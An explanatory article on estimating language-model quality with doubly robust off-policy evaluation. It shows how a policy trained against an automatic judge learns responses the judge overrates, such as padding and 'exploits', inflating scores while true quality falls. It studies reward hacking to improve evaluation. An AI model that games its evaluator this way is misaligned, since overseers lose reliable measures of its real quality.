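# Why doubly robust correction fails when a language-model policy is optimized against the evaluating judge

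## What does a doubly robust estimate do?

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one decision rule would perform, using records that a different rule produced. In the standard examples, a website owner learns only whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement that appeared, and a doctor sees only how a patient fared on the treatment given. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) applied to this problem a technique that statisticians already used for surveys with missing answers. Researchers have since applied it to large language models, where the problem takes a slightly different form.

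In this literature, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model is a policy because, for any prompt x, it gives a probability to every response y that it might produce. Suppose a team has run one model and had people rate a sample of its responses. This model is the logging policy, π0, and the rated sample is the log. The team now has a newer model, the target policy π, and wants to know its value V, which is the average rating the same raters would give its responses to the same kind of prompts. The rating is the true reward, r.

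People could rate the new responses too, but that costs time and money. Rating a clinical summary requires clinical training, as Kim (2026) points out in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, and such expert review is slow. Models also change quickly, so a team's labels tend to be for responses from a model it has already replaced. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) starts from this lag.

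So the team uses a judge, which may be a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings) or a general-purpose language model prompted to give a grade. The judge's score, r̂, is a prediction of r. The judge error is e = r̂ − r, which is positive where the judge overrates a response. In common practice, which Kim criticises, a team checks the judge against human ratings on a small sample and, if they agree well enough, uses the judge alone from then on. But agreement in one setting is weak evidence of agreement in another. Kim cites a comparison by Kumar and colleagues of experts and language-model judges on 21 aspects of empathic communication, in which agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 on weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If the judge error varies that much with what the judge is grading, then the average error will change when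 a new model favours different kinds of response.

### The estimators

Unlike the advertiser, a language-model team can run the target policy before deciding whether to adopt it. Off-policy evaluation usually assumes that this is impossible, but Landesberg and Narayan (2025) observe in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that the assumption is false for language models, where generating text is cheap and grading it to a high standard is expensive. The team can run the new model on ten thousand prompts and have the judge score every response, but it has human labels only for the old responses.

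The simplest estimate uses the fresh responses and ignores the log. Dudík and colleagues call it the direct method:

V̂(direct) = the mean of r̂ over fresh responses from π

Its error is the judge's average error on the new model's responses. Collecting more fresh responses makes the estimate less variable but doesn't reduce that error. Dudík and colleagues point out that people usually fit the reward predictor without knowing π, so it may be accurate in regions that π seldom visits and inaccurate in those it visits often.

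The opposite approach ignores the judge and uses only human labels. The old responses come in the wrong proportions, so the team reweights them. Each logged response gets an importance weight,

w = π(y|x) / π0(y|x),

which is how much likelier that response is under the new model than under the old one. To compute it, the team feeds the logged response to both models, adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes) under each, subtracts one total from the other and takes the exponential. The estimate is then

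V̂(weighted) = (1/n) Σ w·r over the n logged responses.

This gives the right answer on average, because the weights undo the difference in proportions. But it can be very noisy, since a few logged responses with large weights may make up most of the sum.

The doubly robust estimate starts from the direct method and uses the log only to estimate how wrong the judge is. The quantity it reweights is the residual, r − r̂, which is the judge error with its sign reversed:

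V̂ = the mean of r̂ over fresh responses from π + (1/n) Σ w·(r − r̂) over the log

The reason it works fits in a line of algebra. For a given prompt, the average of w·(r − r̂) over the old model's responses is

Σ π0(y|x) · [π(y|x)/π0(y|x)] · (r − r̂) = Σ π(y|x) · (r − r̂).

The old model's probabilities cancel, leaving the average residual over the *new* model's responses, although nobody has labelled any of them. The direct method misses V by exactly this average, so adding it to the direct estimate gives V.

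If the weights are correct, the judge can be wrong by any amount. This is half of the guarantee that gives the doubly robust estimate its name. The other half is that if the judge is correct, every residual averages zero, and multiplying it by a wrong weight leaves that average at zero. Under certain further conditions, the estimate is therefore consistent if either the judge or the weights are correct, meaning that it approaches V as the log and the fresh sample grow. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) proves a version of this for language models and emphasizes the case where the weights are correct. It considers experiments in which researchers assign texts to readers at random and so know the probability of every text in the data. This makes the weights correct by construction, so a bad outcome model, which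 plays the judge's role, cannot bias the result.

Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, note that the two simpler estimates are special cases of the doubly robust estimate. It reduces to the direct method when every weight is zero, and to the estimate from weighted human labels when r̂ is zero everywhere.

### A worked example

Suppose every response is either brief or padded with reassuring detail. Human raters prefer the brief responses. The judge scores those correctly but scores the padded ones too high. The old model pads half of its responses, and the new model pads four out of five.

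| Response type | Share under π0 | Share under π | Weight w | True reward r | Judge score r̂ | Residual r − r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Padded | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 |

The new model's true value is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.54. The direct method gives 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.78, which is 0.24 too high. It also wrongly ranks the new model slightly above the old one, whose value is 0.75 by the judge's scores but 0.60 by the human ratings.

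The correction is an average over the logged responses. Half of them are padded, and each of those contributes 1.6 × (−0.3) = −0.48. The brief ones contribute nothing, so the average is −0.24. Adding this to 0.78 gives 0.54, which is the true value.

The correction is exact only in expectation. If a log of 100 responses happened to contain 45 padded ones, the correction would be −0.216 and the estimate would be 0.564. The estimate's distance from the true value is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the log grows.

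Weighting the human labels alone would also give 0.54 on average, so what does the judge add? In principle, less noise. Take each rating to be exactly the average for its type. The weighted labels are then 0.28 for a brief response and 0.80 for a padded one, with a standard deviation of 0.26. The weighted residuals are 0 and −0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.24. This judge is so poor on padded answers that it buys almost nothing. A judge that overrated padding by only 0.05 would bring the figure down to 0.04, and the team would need far fewer labels for the same precision. (The mean of r̂ over fresh responses has noise of its own, but the team can generate as many of those as it wants.)

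If the weights are slightly off as well, the bias is the average product of the judge's error and the relative error in the logging probabilities, as Dudík and colleagues showed in 2011. Suppose the team believes that the old model padded 62.5% of its answers, when the truth is 50%. The weight on a padded answer drops from 1.6 to 1.28, the correction shrinks to −0.192, and the estimate is 0.588. The relative error in the probability is 1 − 0.5/0.625, or one fifth, so one fifth of the judge's original error of 0.24 remains in the estimate. Much of the method's practical appeal is that two modest errors multiply into a small one, but if the judge's error is large, the weights must be correspondingly accurate to keep the bias small.

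The same paper tested the method on nine public classification datasets. For each example, the experimenters picked one label at random and revealed its outcome, and they repeated this 500 times. The direct method had by far the largest bias. Both weighted estimates were unbiased, and the doubly robust one had the smaller overall error. The conditions were favourable because the random picks covered all labels equally often and no dataset had more than 26 labels to choose from, whereas a language model chooses among more responses than anyone could list.

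### The same formula with every weight set to 1

Many evaluators who correct a judge with human labels use a simpler method, prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed it for scientists with a good predictive model, plenty of unlabelled data and few gold-standard measurements. The method averages the predictions over the unlabelled data, then adds the average residual on the labelled data. In one of the paper's tests, on whether more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, it needed 189 human-labelled images, while the classical approach needed 449.

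In the notation above,

V̂(prediction-powered) = the mean of r̂ over fresh responses from π + (1/n) Σ (r − r̂) over the labelled responses,

which is the doubly robust formula with w = 1 throughout. Nothing is wrong with that when the labelled responses are a random sample of the ones under evaluation, because then the true weights *are* all 1. Kim's design is of this kind. The judge scores every response, the investigator decides which ones go to human raters, and so the investigator knows the chance that any response gets a label. If the judge's scores account for 70% of the variance in human ratings, Kim calculates, 65 human ratings and 2,000 judge scores give the precision of 200 human ratings.

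The team with an old log has labels from π0 but wants to evaluate π. In the two-type example, the unweighted average residual is 0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.15, so the estimate is 0.78 − 0.15 = 0.63. This is 0.09 too high because the correction reflects how often the old model triggered the judge's error, and the new model triggers it more often. Xiang and colleagues show that, in general, the bias equals the average residual under π0 minus the average residual under π. More labels from the old model do not remove this bias, because they only make the estimate of the π0 average more precise. In their simulation, they moved the target's responses by a distance τ in a direction that a deliberately bad predictor ignored. By their formulas, this shifts the average residual by about 2τ, and the error of prediction-powered inference hardly fell as they added labels.

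*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in terms of missing data. The original method treats the chance of receiving a label as constant, so it lacks the doubly robust guarantee when that chance depends on the item. Its inventors extended it to certain shifts between the two samples, but *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) finds no general and theoretically justified treatment of such shifts in existing work. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) tested two refined versions on partly simulated ratings, where the raters and outputs behind the labels differed from those of interest. The confidence intervals missed the true value far more often than they should have.

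Residuals sometimes hardly differ between real language models. Landesberg and Narayan fitted a correction to the judge on one model's responses and checked it on four other policies, using about 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The correction also worked for a copy of the model, a more expensive model and one with a different prompt. It failed on a policy that the experimenters had instructed to be unhelpful, which the corrected judge overrated by 0.31. (The "true" reward in this study was the grade of a stronger language model, GPT-5, so the result concerns disagreement between two models and only indirectly human opinion.) When the residuals match, the weights only add noise, but when they differ, leaving the weights out biases the estimate in a way that can't be detected from old labels, however many there are.

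Including the weights does not reliably improve the estimate either. Xiang and colleagues compared the two formulas on human preference data, across four target policies and two ways of building the judge. The doubly robust estimate had the smaller average error in three of the eight comparisons, and prediction-powered inference had the smaller error in the other five. The models did not expose their token probabilities, so a classifier had to estimate the weights, and the result is therefore evidence more about estimated weights than about the formula.

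### How far apart the two policies are

All of this depends on overlap, the extent to which the logging policy also produces the responses that the target policy favours. At minimum, π0 must give some probability to every response that π might write. Lin and colleagues expect this requirement to rarely cause trouble in practice, partly because developers often tune a model to the relevant kind of text beforehand. Xiang and colleagues are much more concerned, because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, and small differences between the policies at each token build up into weak overlap over a long answer. Both can be right, since a response may have a probability above zero and still be too rare to appear in a log of a thousand responses.

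The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is one rough measure of how far the target policy is from the old one. It is the average of log w over the target policy's responses, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. In the example it is 0.2 × ln 0.4 + 0.8 × ln 1.6, or about 0.19 nats, which is small.

The effective sample size of a weighted sample, (Σw)²/Σw², is the number of equally weighted observations that would give about the same precision. In a log of 1,000 responses, half of them padded, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 1,360, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/1,360, or about 735. Reweighting therefore reduces precision about as much as discarding roughly a quarter of the labels, which most teams would accept.

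Real weights behave worse than this even where they should be trivial. Landesberg and Narayan computed weights for the copy of their logging model, so every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size 100% of the log. It was 26%, which they attribute to unreliable token probabilities. Assuming the weights are right therefore means trusting the software that computes those probabilities as well as the statistics.

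With good overlap and decent weights, the correction handles a judge that overrates padding. In the example, the new model's extra padding could be a coincidence. But developers routinely train language models by rewarding responses that score well with an automatic judge, and training with a judge that gives padding 0.8 and brevity 0.7 pushes a model to pad. In that case, r̂ is both what the developers trained the model to maximise and part of the estimate of how good the model is. What happens to the doubly robust estimate then?

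## Why does training against the judge concentrate its errors?

The judge's average error on the new model's responses splits into two parts, and a check on the old log measures only one of them. By the definition of the importance weight, averaging e over the new model's responses is the same as averaging w·e over the old model's. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the weights average 1, because π0 cancels and the new model's probabilities sum to 1. Writing E_π for an average over the responses of policy π, this gives

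E_π[e] = E_π0[e] + Cov_π0(w, e).

(This assumes overlap. If the new model writes responses that the old one never would, the right-hand side leaves out the errors on them.)

In the padding example, the judge error averages 0.15 under the old model and 0.24 under the new one, so the covariance is 0.09. Prediction-powered inference was off by the same 0.09 because it subtracts the old model's average error but not the covariance.

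A team that validates its judge on logged responses learns about the first term but not the covariance, which depends on a model that may not exist yet. The covariance is the correlation between w and e multiplied by their standard deviations. A judge whose errors are usually small can therefore still have a large average error on the new model if the weights vary a lot and the large ones fall on responses that the judge overrates. Training against the judge makes this happen systematically. If the developers never used the judge, it would happen only by accident, as it did with the policy that Landesberg and Narayan instructed to be unhelpful.

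### The weights after training

Developers who train a language model against a judge often maximise

E_π[r̂] − β·KL(π‖π0),

the average judge score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The number β sets the price of moving. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe the penalty's main purpose as limiting the damage from the judge's errors, by keeping the policy close to the responses on which the judge learned to score. Suppose that the starting model is also the logging policy.

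This problem has an exact solution. For a given prompt, let Z be the sum of π0·exp(r̂/β) over all responses, and let π* = π0·exp(r̂/β)/Z. Solving the second definition for r̂ and substituting it into the objective turns the objective into

β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is π* itself. Its importance weight is

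w = exp(r̂/β)/Z,

which rises with the judge score, and rises faster when β is small. The model that pads four answers in five fits this formula. Its weights are 1.6 and 0.4, a ratio of 4, and the two judge scores differ by 0.1, so it is the optimum for β = 0.1/ln 4, or about 0.072.

The judge score is the true reward plus the judge error, so the weight equals exp(r/β)·exp(e/β)/Z. A point of judge error raises the weight of a response as much as a point of real quality. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but any method that selects responses by their judge score also tends to favor those the judge overrates.

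For a given prompt, w depends on the response only through its judge score, so the covariance depends only on the average error at each score. If responses that score 0.9 are worth 0.9 on average, and likewise at every other score, the covariance is zero and the judge's estimate stays correct even after training. If the judge compresses the scale and scores excellent responses too low, the covariance is negative and the judge understates the gain. But a team can check this calibration only at scores that are common in its log, and training moves the policy towards scores that are rare there.

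### A Gaussian model

To see how large the covariance gets, suppose that for a given prompt the true reward and the judge error are independent and normally distributed under π0, with variances σr² and σe². The judge score then has variance s² = σr² + σe². Suppose also that the average error is zero, so validation on the log shows no bias.

Multiplying a normal density with variance σ² by exp(e/β) and completing the square gives another normal density with the same variance and a mean higher by σ²/β. Because w factors into a part for r and a part for e, training shifts the mean of each in proportion to its variance. The KL divergence is the average of ln w under the new policy, which equals s²/(2β²). The last two columns use σr = 1 and σe = 0.5.

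| Quantity | Formula | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain according to the judge | s²/β | 2.5 | 5 |
| True gain | σr²/β | 2 | 4 |
| Bias | σe²/β | 0.5 | 1 |
| KL divergence from π0 | s²/(2β²) | 2.5 nats | 10 nats |

This judge is good by ordinary standards. On logged responses, its scores have a correlation of 0.89 with the true reward and an average error of zero. Yet at every setting of β, a fifth of the gain it measures is judge error rather than an increase in true reward. In general, the share due to error is σe²/s². The bias grows with the square root of the KL divergence and never levels off.

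The model describes regression to the mean, since a response that scores well above average probably got part of its score from a lucky error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that when a response's score is some amount above average, its expected true reward is above average by only σr²/s² of that amount. They treat this as the mildest case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the model held exactly, a team could estimate the ratio from its log and shrink the judge's scores to match, but the team can't tell from ordinary logged responses whether the same ratio holds for a policy ten nats away from the logging policy.

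True quality still rises without limit in this model, so training against the imperfect judge is worth doing. Only the reported gain is wrong, but that error can still lead to a bad decision. At β = 0.5, the trained policy has a reported gain of 2.5 and a true gain of 2, so the judge would rank it above a rival with a true gain of 2.2 whose developers had never used the judge.

### When true quality falls

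Whether the extra training helps or harms depends on how the judge's errors relate to quality. Differentiating the average true reward of the optimal policy with respect to 1/β gives, for each prompt,

Cov_π(r, r̂) = Var_π(r) + Cov_π(r, e).

Loosening the penalty therefore improves the policy as long as the better of its current responses tend to get higher scores. Quality starts to fall when the judge overrates bad responses so strongly that Cov_π(r, e) drops below −Var_π(r). With independent errors that covariance is zero, so quality never falls in the Gaussian model. In the padding example, Var_π(r) is 0.01 and Cov_π(r, e) is −0.015 under the old model, so training lowers quality from the first step.

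More often, the judge's scores reflect quality for typical responses but not for some rare ones. Suppose the old model gives a plain answer 50% of the time, with true reward 0.4, and a careful answer 49% of the time, with true reward 0.7. The judge scores both correctly. The remaining 1% of answers are exploits, meaning responses that the judge scores far above their true reward and that training can teach the model to produce. In this example, an exploit has a true reward of 0.2 and a judge score of 1.

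| β | KL from π0 (nats) | Share of exploits | Average judge score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 1% | 0.553 | 0.545 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 7% | 0.669 | 0.614 |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 28% | 0.774 | 0.549 |
| 0.05 | 3.84 | 89% | 0.967 | 0.254 |

At first the model mostly replaces plain answers with careful ones, and it improves. Then it starts to produce mostly exploits. By the last row, the judge score is nearly perfect but the true reward is less than half its value before training, even though the judge's average error on the log was 0.008.

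### Measured rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured curves of this shape on language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

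They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, which moves the policy by ln n − (n − 1)/n nats without any training. In reinforcement learning, repeated updates make high-scoring responses more likely, and most of their runs used no KL penalty. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score relative to the starting model followed

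best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·ln d)

where the constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The first is a parabola with its peak at d = a/(2b). The team chose that formula when it had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, as a test of the prediction. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n did for the same improvement, and also for the same deterioration. The distance a policy has moved is therefore a poor guide to how much it exploits a judge, unless the method of optimisation stays fixed.

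The Gaussian model accounts for the first term in these formulas, because its true gain is proportional to d, but it can't produce the second. Gao and colleagues expect that the decline comes mostly from responses unlike the proxy's training data, where its scores no longer follow the gold scores. Larger proxies had a smaller b. The averages are smooth, but results for single prompts can be erratic. When the language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer the proxy scored highest out of 10 was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The answer it scored highest out of 100 was a tornado. The tornado's proxy score was almost four times the sponge's, but its gold score was −0.34.

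The same thing happens with current judges. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to give medical answers, using GPT-4o mini to grade each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, they had both the training judge and a stronger model from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same responses to HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 prompts with criteria written by physicians. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a parallel run on scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak within 600 steps.

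The stronger judge can also be wrong, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They correctly argue that a constant bias in either judge would shift its curve up or down, but could not make one curve fall while the other rises. However, the errors that matter here change with the policy, and the stronger judge may have some of these too. They concede this and point to other signs of exploitation, such as the later models' template-like answers.

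*Better Call Reward* (2026) avoids the difficulty by using questions with known answers, so its accuracy figure doesn't depend on a second judge. This small study trained a legal-reasoning model on a proxy reward and tested it on 320 held-out examples. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

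A better judge can prevent the decline, at least within the range tested so far. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared policies trained against ordinary judges with policies trained against judges that reason before scoring. With the ordinary judges, the training judge's scores again kept rising while a gold-standard judge's scores eventually fell. Policies trained against the reasoning judges received very high scores from the gold-standard judge as well. But the reasoning judges had been trained on the gold-standard judge's own reasoning, which the study found to be essential. Their remaining errors may therefore resemble the gold standard's, and the comparison would not reveal errors that the two share.

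### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty protects the true reward only if very large judge errors are rare enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Kwa and colleagues consider the case where errors make the judge's scores heavy-tailed under π0, while the true reward is light-tailed. They prove that some policies then have an arbitrarily high average judge score and a KL divergence from π0 arbitrarily close to zero, but a true reward no better than π0's.

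A policy can raise the average error substantially while staying close to π0 if it occasionally produces responses with very large errors. Suppose that under π0, the chance that a response's error exceeds t is 1/t³. Take a policy that behaves like π0 except that one response in a thousand has an error above 10,000. Its average error is more than 10 higher, but its KL divergence from π0 is only about 0.02 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of 50 nats.

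The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. It also can't apply to a judge that grades on a fixed scale from 1 to 5, because a bounded score has no tail. Kwa and colleagues list bounding the reward as one remedy. When they examined two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed, though the result for one model on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. By their calculation, a policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the original model and would gain only two or three hundredths of a point in average score.

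Light tails are not sufficient for a good result. Kwa and colleagues show that true quality rises without limit as β goes to zero if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed, the true reward has no upper bound, *and* the two are independent. (The Gaussian model satisfies all of this.) They doubt that independence holds in practice, and they give an example of how little dependence it takes. Let the true reward be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the judge be exactly right except on middling responses, those within one standard deviation of the average, where its error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. The judge is then unbiased at every level of quality. But now keep only the responses that score above 10. A response of that true quality would be ten standard deviations out, while a middling response needs an error of only about four and a half, which is vastly more common.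 Almost everything that passes the threshold is therefore middling, and as the threshold rises further, the average true reward of the selected responses levels off at 1, the top of the middling range, instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the best of the middling responses need the smallest errors to pass, so they come to dominate.)

The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so they think dependence between error and quality most likely explains the falling curves that Gao and colleagues found. They don't rule out that the older reward models Gao and colleagues used had heavier tails, or that a stronger search would find heavy tails in the newer ones.

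### Why held-out data does not help

A judge's accuracy on held-out comparisons gives some indication of how well a policy optimised against it will perform. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the true reward and the others as judges. The rank correlation between a judge's accuracy and the performance of the policy optimised against it was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, but judges of similar accuracy sometimes led to very different policies. With reinforcement learning, accuracy was most informative when the preferred responses in the test pairs ranked near the top. This fits the argument in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) that the judge's accuracy among the best responses is what counts. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large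 Models* (2026), describes a case where judges that reasoned before scoring did better on validation tasks than judges that did not, but often did worse once policies were trained against them. The reasoning judges discussed above showed the opposite result, so how a judge reasons, or how it learned to reason, evidently matters more than whether it reasons at all.

A more ambitious use of held-out data is to train two judges on separate halves of the labels, optimise the policy against the first and evaluate it with the second. Some of the first judge's error comes from chance, such as a few generous ratings in its half. The policy exploits these chance errors, but the second judge doesn't share them, so they no longer inflate the estimate. The rest of the error is systematic. If both judges have the same architecture and learn from the same kind of data, both will overrate padding, and the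 weights that result from optimising against the first judge will correlate with the second judge's errors.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) makes this argument for the direct method in general. The winner's curse is that the option that looks best tends to disappoint, because it looked best partly through error. Earlier work mostly attributed this to random noise, which splitting the sample removes. The paper shows that the direct method's bias is the predictor's average error under the new policy, the left-hand side of the identity above, and that this bias remains after splitting whenever the predictor is systematically wrong.

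In one of their examples, the decision is a single number t between 0 and 1. The outcome rises in a straight line to 1 at t = 0.99, say, then drops to zero at t = 1. The historical data cover all values of t evenly and without noise, and a straight line through the origin fits them almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of about 0.003. According to this line, the best decision is t = 1, with a predicted outcome of 0.995, but the true outcome there is zero. Refitting on fresh data gives the same line and the same error, because a straight line can't fit the drop.

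A more flexible predictor has the same problem, because it needs regularisation, a preference for simple explanations that keeps it from fitting noise. In the second example, almost all refugees in the historical data went to location B. An individual trait predicts whether they found work, and its effect is the same in both places. Since hardly anyone went to A, the data can't show whether the trait helps everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, a common form of regularisation, assigns half the effect to each explanation. Its predictions are excellent for people sent to B but consistently wrong in the same way for A, so the optimiser finds a false benefit in matching people to places. This happens even though the regression could have chosen the correct model.

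To see how often researchers rely on the direct method, Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of *Management Science* for papers that estimate a model from data, use it to optimise a decision and report the improvement. GPT-5.2 narrowed 875 search results to 111, and a manual reading left 55. All but two used the direct method or something equivalent. Thirty-five papers used the same model to choose the policy and evaluate it. Only four used a separate evaluation model trained on held-out data, and 25 cited the model's predictive accuracy to defend their estimates. The sample comes from one journal and favours papers that report a gain in the abstract.

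To measure how large the illusion can be, they simulated assigning refugees to 43 American locations, copying the population and numbers from an influential 2018 study by Bansak and colleagues. In the simulation, a refugee's chance of finding a job depends on the person and the place but not on the combination, so when every location is filled to capacity, no assignment can raise the expected employment rate. They trained predictors on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign 1,000 new ones, and then used the same predictors to estimate how much employment had improved. With the kind of predictor used in the 2018 study, the estimated gain was around 60%, although the true gain was zero. Published studies of refugee matching had claimed gains of 22% to 75%.

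In this simulation, boosted decision trees produced an extreme bias, while a penalised logistic regression and a type of random forest produced moderate ones. Their ranking by bias changed under other settings. Evaluating with models trained on resampled versions of the data removed most of the bias for the random forest, some of it for the boosted trees, and none for the logistic regression, which repeated the same error when retrained.

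Bastani and colleagues note that none of this shows the real refugee assignments were useless. The 2018 team's reply, *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), supports the original claim. It re-estimates the gains by weighting observed outcomes, both alone and in several doubly robust versions. The gains stayed about the same size, and most were statistically significant. A policy optimised against a predictor can therefore perform as well as predicted, but confirming this took real outcomes, weighted towards the new policy's choices.

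## Can the residual term cancel those errors in principle?

The residual term can cancel the judge's errors completely in expectation. Its expected value is −E_π[e] for any judge, including one that the new policy has learned to exploit.

The earlier algebra proves that the residual term can cancel those errors in principle. For a fixed policy and a fixed judge, π0 cancels, and the weighted average residual over the log becomes the average residual over the new model's responses, which is exactly the direct method's error. The ratings may be noisy, as long as they average to r for each prompt and response.

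The cancellation does not depend on the size or cause of e. In the earlier example, exploits make up 1% of the old model's answers and, at β = 0.05, 89% of the new model's. The judge's average score is 0.967 and the true value is 0.254. Each exploit in the log has a weight of about 89 and a residual of −0.8, so it contributes −71.3. The other answers contribute nothing, so the average over the log is −0.713, which brings the estimate down to 0.254.

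The proof also holds when the policy is trained against the judge, because the two needn't be independent. According to Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, a team may compute the policy and the judge from the same dataset, as long as it runs the estimator on a different one. Portugaly and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Unbiased Estimation of the Value of an Optimized Policy*, prove a version for randomized trials, where the policy decides who gets a treatment. Even Bastani and colleagues, who want researchers to give up the direct method, accept that the doubly robust estimate keeps the guarantee of pure weighting. They say that the most effective data split for the direct method takes four separate samples, while the doubly robust estimate with correct weights needs only two, one for all the training and one for the evaluation.

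The proof relies on four conditions. The ratings must average to the true reward. The old model must give nonzero probability to every response the new one can write, or the division by π0 fails. The π0 in the weight must be the probability with which the old model produced the response, or π0 won't cancel. The policy and the judge must be produced without using the log, since otherwise they change whenever the log does.

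### The bias when the weights are wrong

Let ŵ be the weight that the team actually uses. As long as the old model can produce every response the new one writes, the same algebra gives

bias = E_π[e] − E_π0[ŵ·e] = E_π0[(w − ŵ)·e].

The formula also covers the simpler estimates, with ŵ = 0 giving the direct method and ŵ = 1 giving prediction-powered inference. The bias is zero when ŵ = w.

This is the product of weight error and judge error described earlier, averaged over the target policy's responses. Dudík and colleagues treat the target policy as given, so we can expect a decent predictor to have little error on those responses. But training the policy against the judge increases the judge's error on them.

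Suppose the team's records overstate the old model's probability of writing an exploit by a quarter, which makes the weight on exploits a fifth too small. If the policy under evaluation were still the old model, the bias would be one fifth of 0.008, or 0.0016. For the policy trained at β = 0.05, the same error produces a bias of one fifth of 0.713, or 0.143, which is 89 times as large.

The large weights are also the hardest to get right. A response has a large weight because the old model rarely writes it, so a team that has to estimate weights from samples will have few examples to learn from. If a team computes the weights from token probabilities instead, an error of δ nats in a response's total log-probability multiplies its weight by exp(δ). Over 400 tokens, a consistent error of 0.0025 nats per token adds up to one nat and makes the weight wrong by a factor of 2.7. If that factor inflates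 the weights on exploits, the corrected estimate is 1.23 too low, a larger error than the uncorrected judge's, which was 0.71 too high.

Random errors don't cancel, because the exponential turns symmetric noise into an upward bias. If each token's error is independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05, the total over 400 tokens has a standard deviation of 1, and the weights are too large on average by a factor of exp(1/2), or 1.65. The estimate for the trained policy is then −0.21, although no answer in the example is worth less than 0.2.

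### Does the log hold true rewards?

If a team fills its log with the judge's own scores, every residual is r̂ − r̂ = 0, and the doubly robust estimate equals the direct method however good the weights are. Nobody would do this on purpose with a whole log, but a team might do it with part of one. If people rated a random 40% of the logged answers in the padding example and the team used judge scores for the rest, the correction would shrink from −0.24 to −0.096, and the estimate would be 0.684 when the truth is 0.54. Computing the correction from only the human-rated answers would avoid this problem.

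The correction can only remove the difference between the judge and whoever supplied the labels. If the labels come from a second, stronger model with error e′, the proof still holds with that model's scores in place of r. The estimate then converges to V + E_π[e′], the average score the stronger model would give the new policy. If the stronger model overrates padding by 0.1, the estimate converges to 0.62. This is better than 0.78, but training will have inflated the remaining error if the two judges share a weakness. Labels from hurried human raters who favor padding have the same problem.

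### Could the old model have written the response?

A language model turns its raw scores for the next token into probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero, so the model gives every possible response some probability. But most systems don't sample from those probabilities directly. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, count roughly a dozen truncation rules in use, nearly all of which keep the top-ranked tokens and discard the rest. Truncation is an ordinary default. For example, NVIDIA recommends a top-p of 0.95 for running one DeepSeek model locally.

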